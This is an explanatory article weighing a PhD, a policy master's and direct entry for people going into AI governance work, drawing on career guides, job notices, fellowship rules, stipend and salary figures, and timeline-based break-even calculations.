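# Whether AI governance researchers should do a PhD or go directly into policy work

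## What the choice involves: a doctorate, a shorter degree or a policy job

AI governance is the study and practice of how governments, companies and international bodies make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers work on questions such as which tests a company should run before releasing a new model, whether export controls on computer chips work, and what an international agreement on AI would have to contain. The field has no standard degree and no licensing exam. People have come to it with and without doctorates, from computer science, law, political science, philosophy and the civil service.

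Anyone who wants to join them has to decide how long to study first. A doctorate takes three to six years. A policy master's (a degree in public policy, international affairs or security studies) takes one or two. Other people skip further study and apply for a junior job or a policy fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term post that trains newcomers or places them in government, a legislature or a think tank. No known study compares the careers of similar people who chose differently, so most of the evidence on the choice is informed opinion, job notices and a few counts of staff, although the time and money involved are easier to establish.

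### The work and the people who pay for it

*AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides the field roughly into four kinds of work. Some researchers draft specific policies and weigh the trade-offs between them, while others ask which policies could pass and how an agency would enforce them. Technical researchers study computing hardware, security standards for AI companies and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, and forecasters measure how fast AI capabilities are growing. The guide's main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank whose staff began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. Once the government wanted expertise, CSET researchers testified to Congress, and the centre's founding director went on to advise the president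 on technology and national security. But 80,000 Hours also reports that several experts warn that much governance research may prove useless, and that even after a policy passes it is hard to tell whether a given piece of research made a difference.

Four kinds of employer pay for this work, and their entry rules differ.

Universities employ researchers to publish and train students, and they almost always require a doctorate. In *Postdoctoral Researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, a notice for a junior research post, the Oxford Martin School sought people who held a doctorate or had nearly finished one.

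Think tanks research policy from outside government and try to inform the people who make it. They mostly produce reports and briefings and talk with officials. Degrees matter to them, though they are less rigid about them. When hiring, American think tanks and the executive branch care more about graduate degrees than congressional offices do, according to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*.

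In the United States, a government policy job can be in an executive agency or in Congress. Someone might work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for national security risks, or advise a member of Congress on a bill. Congressional jobs are generally easier to get without a graduate degree.

AI companies also hire governance staff, for example to work on the safety rules a company sets for its own models. These jobs may give real influence over how a company handles risk. The drawback, according to 80,000 Hours, is that the employee may also be helping the company build more capable systems.

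People move between these employers, so they can face a degree requirement later in their careers that their first job didn't have. For example, a congressional aide with only a bachelor's degree may not qualify for a senior agency post they later want.

### How each route works

An American PhD usually begins with courses and exams that cover the material of a master's degree, so students can enter straight from a bachelor's. They then write a dissertation, and the whole degree takes five or six years on average. The University of Chicago's public policy school describes a program of at least four years in its *Program Details*, but this is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how long the degree will take.

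A British doctorate is mostly research from the start. Oxford calls its doctorate a DPhil, and the University of Oxford's *DPhil in Engineering Science* lists an expected length of three to four years full time, or six to eight part time. Students usually take a master's first, which narrows the gap with the United States because a one-year master's and a four-year DPhil take five years in total. However, the AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, an Oxford place in technical AI governance and safety, did not require a master's, only a strong first degree in a technical subject.

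Doctoral students in Britain and the United States often pay no tuition. A British studentship of this kind covers the fees and adds a stipend, and American universities generally fund their PhD students in full. Master's students more often have to pay. When Georgetown University ran short of money, it looked to admit more master's students for their tuition, while its doctoral students counted as a cost, according to The Hoya's *Ph.D. Programs in Flux as GU Directs Admissions Reductions*.

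A typical full-time policy master's in America lasts two academic years, with required courses in the first, an internship in the summer between, and electives or a group project for an outside client in the second. Some programmes take as little as nine months. Universities in Washington often hold classes in the evening so that students can work in policy at the same time, which means they give up much less work and income. Admission is easier than for most academic degrees. 80,000 Hours puts acceptance rates at the top policy schools between 15% and 50%.

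Direct entry is a looser category. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, runs three-month fellowships in both cities. It also hires Research Scholars for one year and more experienced Research Fellows for two, with the possibility of renewal, according to its openings page. The term "direct" can mislead, because many American policy fellowships require an advanced degree. Some accept college graduates, but a person who skips graduate school is ineligible for many of them.

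### GovAI and Oxford

GovAI used to be part of Oxford but is now a nonprofit. It traces its start to Yale in 2016, with Allan Dafoe as founding director. In 2018 it became a centre at Oxford, inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a university research group. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not let him hold both appointments, and GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his Oxford one. GovAI's leaders had already been considering a nonprofit, partly to reduce administration, and they announced its relaunch as one in October 2021.

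Oxford later set up a separate group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), which the Oxford Martin School announced in September 2023 in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023). AIGI is part of the university and, with the engineering department, hosts the *Technical AI Governance Programme*, whose funded DPhil places are called TAIG studentships. A philanthropic grant of about £4.25 million over four years, listed in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025), funded the programme.

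The two organisations still overlap. Robert Trager, who co-directs AIGI, is also GovAI's International Governance Lead, according to the AIGI profile *Robert Trager*. So a year at GovAI may well bring a researcher into contact with Oxford academics, though it is a job and does not lead to a degree.

### A worked example of the cost

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sets a minimum stipend for the doctoral students it supports, which is £21,805 for 2026–27, up from £20,780 the year before (*Guidance for training grant holders*). Oxford's engineering department follows that rate. Its February 2026 notice, *Research Studentship in Computer Engineering for AI-Driven Manufacturing*, offered £20,780 a year tax-free for four years, and by June the University of Oxford's *PhD Studentship* (2026), for a project on batteries, offered £21,805. Neither project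 concerns governance, but they show what a standard Oxford studentship pays.

GovAI's July job notice, *Research Scholar* (2026), lists a typical London salary of £75,000 to £103,500. Before tax, that is between three and a half and nearly five times the stipend.

Tax narrows the gap between the scholar and the student to roughly £32,000 to £48,000 over the year. At the income tax and National Insurance rates for 2026–27, £75,000 leaves the scholar about £54,000 and £103,500 leaves about £70,000, before any pension contributions or student loan repayments.

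That gap may not last all four years, because the Scholar contract lasts 12 months and GovAI does not renew it, although scholars may apply for its longer posts. Pay on the direct route in years two to four depends on the next job, which is not guaranteed. The Scholar post is also competitive, and many people who enter policy work directly would start as a research assistant or junior official, which is likely to pay less. The PhD studentship also covers fees (£5,238 a year at UKRI's standard level), UKRI has raised the minimum stipend every year since 2017–18, and the student leaves with a doctorate.

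Later pay does not necessarily make up for the earnings lost during a doctorate, at least in academia. TSG Lab, an Oxford research group, advertised a two-year postdoctoral post at AIGI in 2026 with a salary of £49,119 to £58,265. The top of that scale is well below the bottom of GovAI's usual London range. On these figures, the reason to do a DPhil has to be something other than early earnings, such as the research itself or access to posts that require the degree.

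### When each route ends

GovAI's next summer fellowships run from 7 June to 27 August 2027, and Oxford's next engineering DPhils start on 4 October. A fellow could finish the programme and begin a job before then.

| Route begun in 2027 | Usual length | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI summer fellowship | 3 months | August 2027 |
| Policy master's | 1–2 years | 2028 or 2029 |
| Oxford DPhil, full time | 3–4 years | 2030 or 2031 |
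| One-year master's, then a DPhil | 4–5 years | 2031 or 2032 |
| US PhD | 5–6 years | 2032 or 2033 |
| Oxford DPhil, part time | 6–8 years | 2033 to 2035 |

These are expected lengths, and a student who loses their funding or supervisor will take longer. Doctoral students can publish and advise people before finishing the degree. The dates mark when a person becomes free to work full-time elsewhere.

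### Fewer places in the United States

An American PhD has also become harder to enter. Fifty-five major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, the second substantial fall in a row, according to Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. Applications from American students rose 3% over the same year, while those from abroad fell 21%. Miller and Smith blame cancelled grants and uncertain budgets for the fall in admissions. They have an interest in that explanation, because they work for the association that represents these universities and are arguing for more federal research money, but the deans and department chairs who have spoken about their own cuts mostly say the same.

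Computer science has the best data. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* shows that the number of new doctoral students across all computing fields fell 12.8%, from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025, in departments that reported both years. The association's *Doctoral Programs* chapter covers a smaller group of departments with records back to 2020. Their new computer science enrolments fell 15% in one year but were still almost 18% above the 2020 level. Rising demand has made places harder to get as much as the fall in enrolments has. Applications to the same group rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to about 35,500 in 2025.

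For public policy and political science, the evidence comes from individual universities, and some programmes have stopped admitting new students. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy paused admissions to both of its PhD programmes for 2026–27, according to the Chicago Maroon's *UChicago to Cut Some Ph.D., Master's Admissions for 2026–27*. The New School in New York did the same with its doctorate in *Public and Urban Policy (PhD)*, citing a review of the programme. George Washington University halted new admissions to five doctoral programmes, including political science, according to The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US*. *Harvard's slashing of PhD numbers is long overdue* (Snider, 2026) cites estimates that Harvard is cutting PhD numbers by 50% to 70% across the social sciences. Yale plans smaller cuts of 13% in the humanities and social sciences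 and 5% in science and engineering, according to Yale Alumni Magazine.

Some of the cuts may be temporary. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which had cut admissions by roughly half, plans to raise them again next year, according to a Harvard Crimson report that the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) reproduced in May. The University of Arizona admitted 3% more domestic doctoral students, while comparable public universities admitted an average of 13% fewer, according to its announcement *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*. Anyone applying to start in 2027 should ask each department how many students it will admit, if any, before paying the application fee.

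## What career guides advise, and how urgency changes the advice

Most of the written advice on this choice comes from organisations that help people into policy jobs, and nearly all of it is about the United States. They usually recommend getting some work experience and then a short degree. They recommend a PhD only to people who want a research career or a job that requires one. The advice was less settled in 2017, when the field had few jobs.

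### The advice in 2017

In June 2017, 80,000 Hours published an early guide to the field, Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made no general recommendation for or against doing a PhD. The guide advised readers to know a little about many disciplines and one of them deeply, and to get experience in or around a government or company, because much of what matters in policy-making is not written down in books. For people who had just finished a PhD, Brundage suggested the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which place people with technical backgrounds in Congress and federal agencies.

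Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Miles Brundage this question in an interview the same month (Wiblin 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*). Brundage replied that there was no clear answer for everyone. A PhD opened up more jobs, he said, partly because universities tie posts and pay grades to degrees, but students gave up work and income to get one. He thought part-time study might give some people the benefits of both a PhD and work.

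A student who started a PhD in 2017 gave up less than one who starts now, because there were few jobs in the field. Wiblin often met able people who wanted to work on AI policy and could find hardly anyone hiring. Brundage also predicted in his guide that putting long-term AI policy into practice would not become critical for years, so people without credentials could reasonably spend the next few years learning. Later that year, 80,000 Hours wrote in *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (2017) that many of the people it coached were too reluctant to apply.

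The Oxford part of the 2017 advice is now the most outdated. Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, contributed an appendix on possible PhD supervisors. He considered Allan Dafoe the most promising option, and the fallback was to take an Oxford doctorate in something else and collaborate with the Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe has since left Oxford, and the institute closed in 2024. 80,000 Hours now warns readers that the whole guide is probably out of date. Beckstead also suggested spending between 50 and 500 hours alone on a research question to see whether you can make progress, and that advice is less dated.

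### Research experience first

80,000 Hours still recommends a version of that test. In its current review of AI policy research, it ranks research experience as the most important qualification and counts experience from jobs, university courses, internships and independent projects. A doctorate is one way to get that experience. Some research roles require an advanced degree, and having one can help with others, but 80,000 Hours warns that it takes a lot of time.

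The suggested test is for a newcomer to write analyses of existing AI policy work, publish them on a blog and ask people in the field for comments. If a month or so brings little encouragement or progress, they should stop working alone and might do better in a fellowship or a graduate programme, since many researchers need mentors and colleagues to do their best work. That need is a fair argument for a doctorate, which comes with a supervisor. But a three-month fellowship also comes with one, and it lets people who dislike the work find out sooner.

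The advice changes somewhat for government jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists policy master's degrees as particularly useful in Washington, along with law degrees and PhDs in relevant fields. Employers often require or strongly prefer one of these degrees for senior roles, and having one can let someone enter government at a higher level. 80,000 Hours also advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time, and it prefers junior posts at think tanks. The value of going directly into policy work therefore depends on the job, and four years in a low-level agency post might leave someone with less influence than four years of study would.

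### The master's as the default

In its guide to policy master's degrees, 80,000 Hours lists the policy master's, the law degree and the PhD as three common graduate degrees among American policy professionals. It recommends the master's to most of them because it is the shortest, cheapest and most practical, though tuition at the top schools runs from about $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid. It also advises most new graduates to work for one to three years first, to find out whether they like policy before paying for a degree in it. The average student in these master's programs is about 26 and has worked for around three years.

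According to the guide, a PhD is a stronger option for people who want to keep an academic career open or want policy jobs that require a doctorate, such as senior posts in science policy and research funding. The same is true for those who can spend the PhD researching a relevant policy topic, or who need the funding that usually comes with it.

Needing the money, on its own, looks like the weakest of these reasons. A student could enroll in a funded PhD and leave with a master's after two years. But 80,000 Hours warns that applying with this plan may be unethical, and that the first two years of a PhD mostly teach research methods, which a future policy official may not need. It suggests this option only for people who are seriously considering finishing the PhD, or who have already enrolled and changed their minds.

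80,000 Hours generally advises against doing a doctorate in science or engineering to get into policy. Such degrees take years and teach little about how government works, although people who want one anyway, or already have one, can move into policy afterwards. The objection only partly applies to Oxford's studentships in technical AI governance, because their students research a relevant topic from the start, which meets one of the four conditions. But a DPhil in an engineering department is unlikely to teach students how to write a memo for a minister, and it won't introduce them to many people in Washington.

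80,000 Hours also worries that untrained people who go straight into hard and important problems will do harm by lowering the quality of analysis or launching badly planned projects. It thinks a PhD reduces that risk, but it says the same of a master's, so the argument mostly supports getting some training rather than none.

The guide is based on its authors' several years of work in Washington, background reading and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. These sources are decent evidence of how people get hired but poor evidence of what a degree adds, since people who did well tend to credit the path they took. The guide suggests looking up the education of senior policymakers you admire, who probably have graduate degrees, but acknowledges in a note that talent, money and parental support help people get both the degree and the job. This is a selection effect, meaning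 that the pattern comes from who gets a degree rather than from what the training did for them.

Advice from outside this circle is similar. In Behavioral Scientist, Chris Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago's public policy school, tells applicants that a PhD makes sense for people who want to be professional researchers and teachers, and that a master's suits those who want to influence policy and practice. The national security publication War on the Rocks cites a survey in which nearly three quarters of international relations professionals had no PhD. It adds that doctoral programmes in professional schools of public and international affairs tend to support a wider range of careers than those in political science departments.

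Political scientists are more favorable toward the degree. The American Political Science Association's guide to careers outside universities, APSA (2024), points to well-paid, policy-relevant jobs that require a doctorate, including think tank fellowships. It warns that PhD advisers often know little about these jobs and so rarely encourage students to pursue them. The association has an interest in the value of the PhD, but this warning criticizes its own members, so it is probably right. A doctoral student who wants to work in policy should expect to look for contacts and job leads outside the department.

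### The Washington sequence

According to 80,000 Hours, policy professionals in Washington tend to advise new graduates to start with a year or two in Congress or at a think tank. After that comes a policy master's or a law degree, preferably in Washington and alongside part-time work, and then a full-time policy fellowship that leads to a better job. They reason that the first job is the hardest to get and brings contacts who help with the next. They advise people who want to work in an executive agency to finish their degree before joining, so that they don't enter at too junior a level.

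A PhD fits badly into this sequence because it takes so long. It may let someone enter government at a higher grade, but perhaps no higher than they would have reached by working during those years. It's also of little use in most congressional offices. The usual exceptions are people who have already started a PhD, want a job outside American policy that requires one, or are aiming at agencies that value the degree. The best examples of such agencies are DARPA and IARPA, whose programme managers run large budgets for defence and intelligence research.

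British doctorates are another exception, because they can take as little as three years, which strengthens the case for Oxford. But British programs don't include the guided survey of the whole field that American coursework provides, and their graduates may find it harder to become professors in the United States.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people for technology policy jobs and places them in Washington, focuses on how to enter the field. In June 2026 its newsletter, *Launchpad*, published advice for summer interns by Jarom Gordon, a staff member who had recently been an intern. Gordon tells them to choose a specific goal, meet people one at a time and leave with one or two good pieces of the kind of writing the job requires. A think tank wants a policy brief or a blog post, while a congressional office would rather see a good letter to a constituent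 than a ten-page research paper. Doctoral students mostly practise writing longer pieces that take more time, so they would need to build that portfolio separately.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service does leave room for a doctorate in its written advice. Its guide to paying for a policy master's, last updated in 2024, lists doing a PhD instead as one way to cover the cost, along with scholarships, loans and studying abroad. Horizon's fellowship shows that the last step of the Washington sequence doesn't always depend on the earlier ones. The notice for the 2027 fellowship, which Rutgers University posted for its students, invited candidates from entry level to senior, required no policy experience and accepted undergraduates who would graduate by that summer.

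These guides agree, but they aren't independent. 80,000 Hours adapted its master's guide from another guide to the same degrees, cites the Washington professionals as support, and sends readers to Horizon's website. Much of the advice probably comes from a few dozen people who know one another and mostly took the route they recommend. It is likely to be sound on how Washington hires, but it is much less informative about Britain or about people whose main aim is research.

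### Does urgency rule out a doctorate?

If AI will transform society within a few years, someone who starts a long degree now may graduate after the most important decisions have been made. 80,000 Hours accepts that this counts against any graduate degree, and most strongly against a six-year American PhD on an unrelated topic. But it thinks urgency is rarely a decisive reason for someone who wants to work in AI policy to skip a policy master's.

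People who reason about timelines often mistake a median forecast for a date. In January 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. They gave only a 7% chance that AGI would come in 2027 itself, a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, and an 11% chance that it would not come before 2050.

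Those odds can be used to estimate roughly how much of a career's value a six-year delay would lose. The forecasters thought there was a 9% chance that AGI by the question's definition already existed, which leaves 91%. If work is worthless once AGI arrives, someone who started their career in 2029 would keep 41/91 of its value, or about 45%. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

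This estimate overstates what a student loses by doing a PhD first in some ways, because work probably won't become worthless on the day AGI arrives and doctoral students do some useful work before graduating. It also understates the loss by counting every future in which AGI comes after 2029 as though the student had lost nothing by waiting, when in many of them only a few years would remain before AGI. The forecast is also old. Its median date now falls before Oxford's next doctoral intake, in October 2027, so anyone applying for that intake needs a current forecast, and even that will be very uncertain.

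The stronger argument for a doctorate is that personal fit can matter more than starting policy work a few years sooner or later. Supervisors differ greatly in how much time and direction they give, and research groups differ in how closely people work together. Many students find the work isolating and become depressed. Someone who suits research and has a good supervisor may do far more useful work than they would in a policy job they disliked, and the reverse is just as possible. After any coursework, a doctorate also resembles a junior research job, and people who enter policy directly spend their first years learning too, so the degree is not purely a delay. If a career requires a doctorate, skipping the degree rules that career out rather than starting it sooner.

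Timelines still matter, however well a PhD fits someone. If AGI is forecast to arrive sooner, a PhD has to be a better fit to justify the years it takes, so some people for whom it was only slightly better should now go straight to work. Nobody can work out how many PhDs the field needs and assign people accordingly, but nobody has to, since each person's own calculation changes when there is less time. Short timelines also put academic research at a particular disadvantage, because if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from systems like today's largest models, which researchers inside AI companies can study more easily than doctoral students can.

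### An illustration of the break-even point

The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose a person has T years in which to influence AI policy, starting from the day they would begin either the job or the degree. In direct work they produce one unit of useful output a year, so the total is T. A four-year doctorate allows a quarter of that output during the degree, which comes to one unit, and leaves T − 4 years afterwards. If the graduate then produces m units a year, the two routes are equal when

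1 + m(T − 4) = T, so m = (T − 1)/(T − 4).

With six years available, the graduate has to be 2.5 times as productive as they would have been without the degree. That multiple falls to 1.5 with ten years and about 1.2 with twenty. The same method works for other degrees. The table assumes that a master's student can work half-time in policy, as many in Washington do, and that an American PhD student produces a quarter of their normal output for six years.

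| Degree | T = 6 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy master's, 2 years at half output | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Doctorate, 4 years at a quarter | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| US PhD, 6 years at a quarter | No time left | 2.13 | 1.32 |

The figures support 80,000 Hours' view that urgency rarely rules out a master's. Even with six years left, a graduate would need to be only 25% more effective to make up for the time spent studying. An American PhD would take up all six years, leaving no time to use it.

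Uncertainty about T strengthens the case for a doctorate more than one might expect. Suppose a person thinks six years and twenty years are equally likely. Direct work then yields 13 units on average. The doctoral student produces one unit during the degree and then has either two or sixteen years left, nine on average, so the break-even multiple is 12/9, or about 1.33. This is much closer to the multiple for twenty years than to the one for six, because most of the working years lie in the longer future. If a year of work counts double in the short future, perhaps because fewer people will have had time to prepare, the multiple rises to 1.45.

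The result also depends heavily on how much a student produces. Someone whose thesis is on a live policy question might manage half of normal output instead of a quarter, which lowers the multiple for six years from 2.5 to 2. If the person who goes straight to work also spends two years at half output while learning the job, the multiple falls to 1.5. Reasonable people could disagree about both inputs, and that disagreement changes the result about as much as moving T from six years to ten.

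Nobody has measured m, and it surely varies from person to person. The comparison hardly makes sense for someone who wants to be a professor, since they would not get the job without a doctorate. For a congressional aide, m might be close to one, in which case the degree never makes up for the influence lost while studying. The calculation also leaves out money, enjoyment, the chance of dropping out and the possibility that AI will do much of the research by the time the student graduates.

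It also assumes that a policy job is available. 80,000 Hours notes that people commonly apply for several dozen policy positions before getting one, and suggests that someone who has tried a few dozen without success should consider graduate school. For that person, the alternative to a degree may be another year of applications. Students usually apply for doctorates most of a year before they start, so it makes sense to apply for jobs, fellowships and perhaps one or two well-matched doctorates in the same season, then compare offers. The risk is that people accept a university place because it is the easiest next step, a concern 80,000 Hours raises about master's degrees.

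## What employers require and which degrees their staff hold

Readers can check the advice in career guides against employers' own requirements. Few of the most important employers and fellowships in AI governance require a doctorate, although many of them hire people who have one.

### GovAI and AIGI

GovAI has no degree requirement for its research jobs. It says the most promising candidates for its one-year Research Scholar post typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience, but that it has hired talented people with less. Candidates need some expertise in a relevant field, some familiarity with AI governance and evidence that they can do excellent work. GovAI's list of opportunities includes no general career guide, so its job notices are the best statement of its view on qualifications.

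GovAI expects more of candidates for the two-year post described in *Research Fellow*, because Research Fellows work more independently and supervise junior researchers. It has no strict educational requirement for this post either, but it expects strong candidates to have several years of research or policy experience and a record of good output. It doesn't say whether those years should come from a doctorate or a job. A PhD on a current question in AI policy would probably count for a lot, and one on an unrelated subject for less, since GovAI also wants broad familiarity with the field.

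GovAI can manage without a degree requirement partly because it tests applicants. Applicants for both posts submit the same written application and then take an abstract reasoning assessment. Those who advance do a paid work test from home, and some teams set a second one. Two interviews and reference checks follow. Research Fellow candidates also write a detailed agenda for their first two years. The process for the three-month fellowship in London is similar but shorter, with an automated assessment of about 20 minutes and a single interview, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Neither that programme nor its Washington counterpart, the GovAI *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, has strict degree requirements.

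A work test is usually a small piece of the job, such as a short policy analysis. It lets an employer judge someone's research directly rather than by their degree. But a doctorate may help someone reach that stage, because publications and a thesis are easy to cite as evidence in a written application. A doctorate also gives people practice at planning two years of research. GovAI doesn't publish how many applicants without graduate degrees pass the first round. It describes recommendations from its network as one of its best routes to strong candidates, which probably favours people who already know researchers in the field, whether through a university or a job.

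Much of the field's hiring is for work other than research. GovAI lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. A doctorate is a slow way to prepare for most of these jobs.

AIGI, the Oxford group, has stayed closer to the usual academic rule, though its wording has loosened since 2023, when its notice asked for a doctorate or something close to one. In November 2026, Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* listed an AIGI postdoctoral post on AI verification (checking whether data centres comply with rules on computation). The post required "doctoral-level or equivalent expertise" in a technical area of AI, so an experienced machine learning engineer without a PhD could presumably apply.

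That change is weak evidence that a political scientist or lawyer can do without a doctorate. AIGI may have relaxed its wording because good AI engineers are hard to recruit on academic pay. The Oxford Martin School still wanted a finished or nearly finished doctorate for a post on the economics of technological change in another of its programmes. The AIGI job is also a postdoctoral post, so applicants without a doctorate will be competing mostly with people who have one.

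### Fellowships in Washington

The year-long AAAS fellowship, which Brundage suggested to new PhDs, has the strictest degree requirement of the main American technology policy fellowships. Applicants must be US citizens with a doctorate, or with a master's in engineering plus at least three years of professional experience after it, according to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology*. The doctorate can be in a social science, according to Drexel University's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships*, so a political scientist who wrote a thesis on AI treaties would meet the degree requirement.

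This rule matters because the programme is large. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows for 2025–26, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. The programme has continued despite the recent cuts in Washington. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists staff responsible for 2026–27 placements in more than a dozen agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Applicants for that year could apply directly to a group of fellows working on AI in Congress, or to a new scheme with placements in nonprofits, think tanks and companies, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

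The Horizon fellowship has no degree requirement, but a PhD affects the level at which fellows enter. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD. They earn a base salary of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Fellows at the next level typically have either a PhD or at least three years of relevant experience. They earn $130,000 and can also work in Congress or at a federal agency. A senior level, new in 2027, is for people with about 12 or more years of experience.

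In effect, Horizon treats a PhD as worth about three years of relevant work. An American PhD takes longer, so someone who could get a relevant job straight after college would reach the middle level sooner by working. An Oxford DPhil takes closer to three years, at least for a student who doesn't need a master's first. The comparison is less useful for someone who can't find relevant work, because three years in an unrelated job may not count.

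TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, requires early-career applicants to have two to six years of experience after their bachelor's degree and counts time spent on a master's or PhD, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Someone who has just finished a two-year master's can therefore apply, while a new college graduate can't. Staying on for a PhD doesn't change the master's graduate's eligibility until they reach seven or eight years, when the mid-career track begins. The selectors first read applications with the names removed, and each application includes a technology policy memo, which serves a similar purpose to GovAI's work test.

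TechCongress has also become less strict about what counts as a technical background. In its first few years it looked for people with science and engineering degrees or experience, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). It has since taken journalists, economists and public health researchers. But it is much smaller than the AAAS programme and placed only 15 fellows in January 2026.

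The Presidential Management Fellows programme, a well-known route into the US federal government for people with advanced degrees, has closed. Lawfare describes it as a two-year, entry-level fellowship. An executive order called for its end in February 2025, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program*. The final rule came out on 11 August that year, and ten days later Ackerman (2025), in *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) Program*, told managers at the Interior Department how to wind the programme down. The 80,000 Hours guide to master's degrees still mentions it as an option after a good master's. The programme's fellows came disproportionately from Washington's policy schools, so the closure weakens the case for a policy master's more than the case for a PhD.

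### Federal pay grades

Most federal agencies rank their jobs on a scale called the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. Higher grades bring more pay and usually more responsibility. A bachelor's degree can qualify someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9 and a PhD for GS-11, though applicants can often substitute relevant experience for the degree.

A PhD therefore lets someone start two grades above a person with a master's, but the advantage may not last long. A year of suitable work at GS-9 level has traditionally been enough to qualify for GS-11. Someone with a two-year master's could reach GS-11 about a year after joining, when a classmate who chose an American PhD instead would still have two or three years of study left. This assumes that the master's graduate gets a federal job promptly and that their agency has a GS-11 post for them.

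80,000 Hours also gives the share of federal employees at each grade by their highest degree.

| Grade | Bachelor's | Master's or equivalent | PhD or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% |
| GS-11 | 34.3% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| GS-12 | 35.8% | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| GS-13 | 39.5% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| GS-14 | 40.4% | 31.1% | 9.7% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% |

PhDs are far more common at the top of the federal General Schedule (GS) pay scale than at the bottom, but they are a minority even there. At GS-15, people with a master's outnumber PhDs by more than two to one, and people with only a bachelor's outnumber them by three to one. A doctorate is not a general requirement for senior federal work.

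The table covers the whole government, so it includes senior scientists and engineers whose jobs have little to do with policy. Graduate degrees are much more common in some offices with policy influence. Almost 90% of employees at the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, have one, compared with 46% of GS-15 employees overall. 80,000 Hours doesn't give a year for the data, but the figures probably predate the 2025 changes to the federal workforce, since its guide still recommends the Presidential Management Fellows programme.

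### Think tanks

The best-known figures on think tanks are also old. In *Devaluing the Think Tank*, Troy (2012) reviewed public information on the education of think tank scholars. PhDs made up 53% of scholars at a group of think tanks founded before 1960, 23% at those founded from 1960 to 1980, and 13% at those founded later. People often credit these numbers to Daniel Drezner's book *The Ideas Industry* (2017), which repeated them.

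Troy's explanation is that the older think tanks modelled themselves on universities, while many newer ones exist to promote a party or a cause. Troy criticises this change and cites the PhD figures as evidence of it, but accepts that people can do high-level policy work without an advanced degree. Troy calls the groups representative but doesn't name their think tanks or give the number of scholars, so the count is hard to repeat.

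Troy's figures are a poor guide to think tanks that work on AI. Some, such as RAND and Brookings, are old, but CSET opened in 2019, seven years after Troy's article. Although it is new, CSET is a research centre within a university rather than an advocacy group. There is no well-known count of degrees at AI think tanks to compare with Troy's.

80,000 Hours reports that, among think tanks in general, many offer junior jobs to people with a bachelor's degree, while senior posts usually require at least a master's and often a PhD. Employers often treat a master's plus several years in policy or government as roughly equivalent to a PhD, and a person who skips the PhD has time to gain that experience.

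### Why a common degree may not be a useful one

A PhD may help people get promoted, but selection effects could produce the pattern in the federal table even if the degree had no effect.

PhDs can be more common among senior policy staff than among entrants even if the degree does nothing to help people advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people enter policy work and 200 of them are unusually able. Of those 200, 40% have a PhD, compared with 10% of the other 800, so each group has 80 PhDs. Suppose also that 30% of the unusually able people reach a senior post and 5% of the others do, whether or not they have a PhD. Of the 100 people who reach senior posts, 28 will have a PhD, although only 16% of entrants did. People with a PhD would then be about twice as likely to reach a senior post as people without one.

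Age also makes staff degrees harder to interpret. Senior staff have had more time to collect degrees, and many federal employees take a master's after they join, often with their agency paying. Senior staff also entered the job market decades ago, when employers may have had different requirements. Degrees differ by field as well. An economist or a biologist may need a doctorate to get a research job, while a lawyer doing similar policy work has a law degree.

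The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because people who reach senior posts without a PhD may be exceptional in ways that made the degree unnecessary. Their success is therefore weak evidence that an average applicant could do the same.

Staff counts also leave out rejected applicants. If half of a think tank's scholars have PhDs, the degree looks helpful if only a quarter of applicants had one, but not if three quarters did. Employers rarely publish the share of applicants with PhDs.

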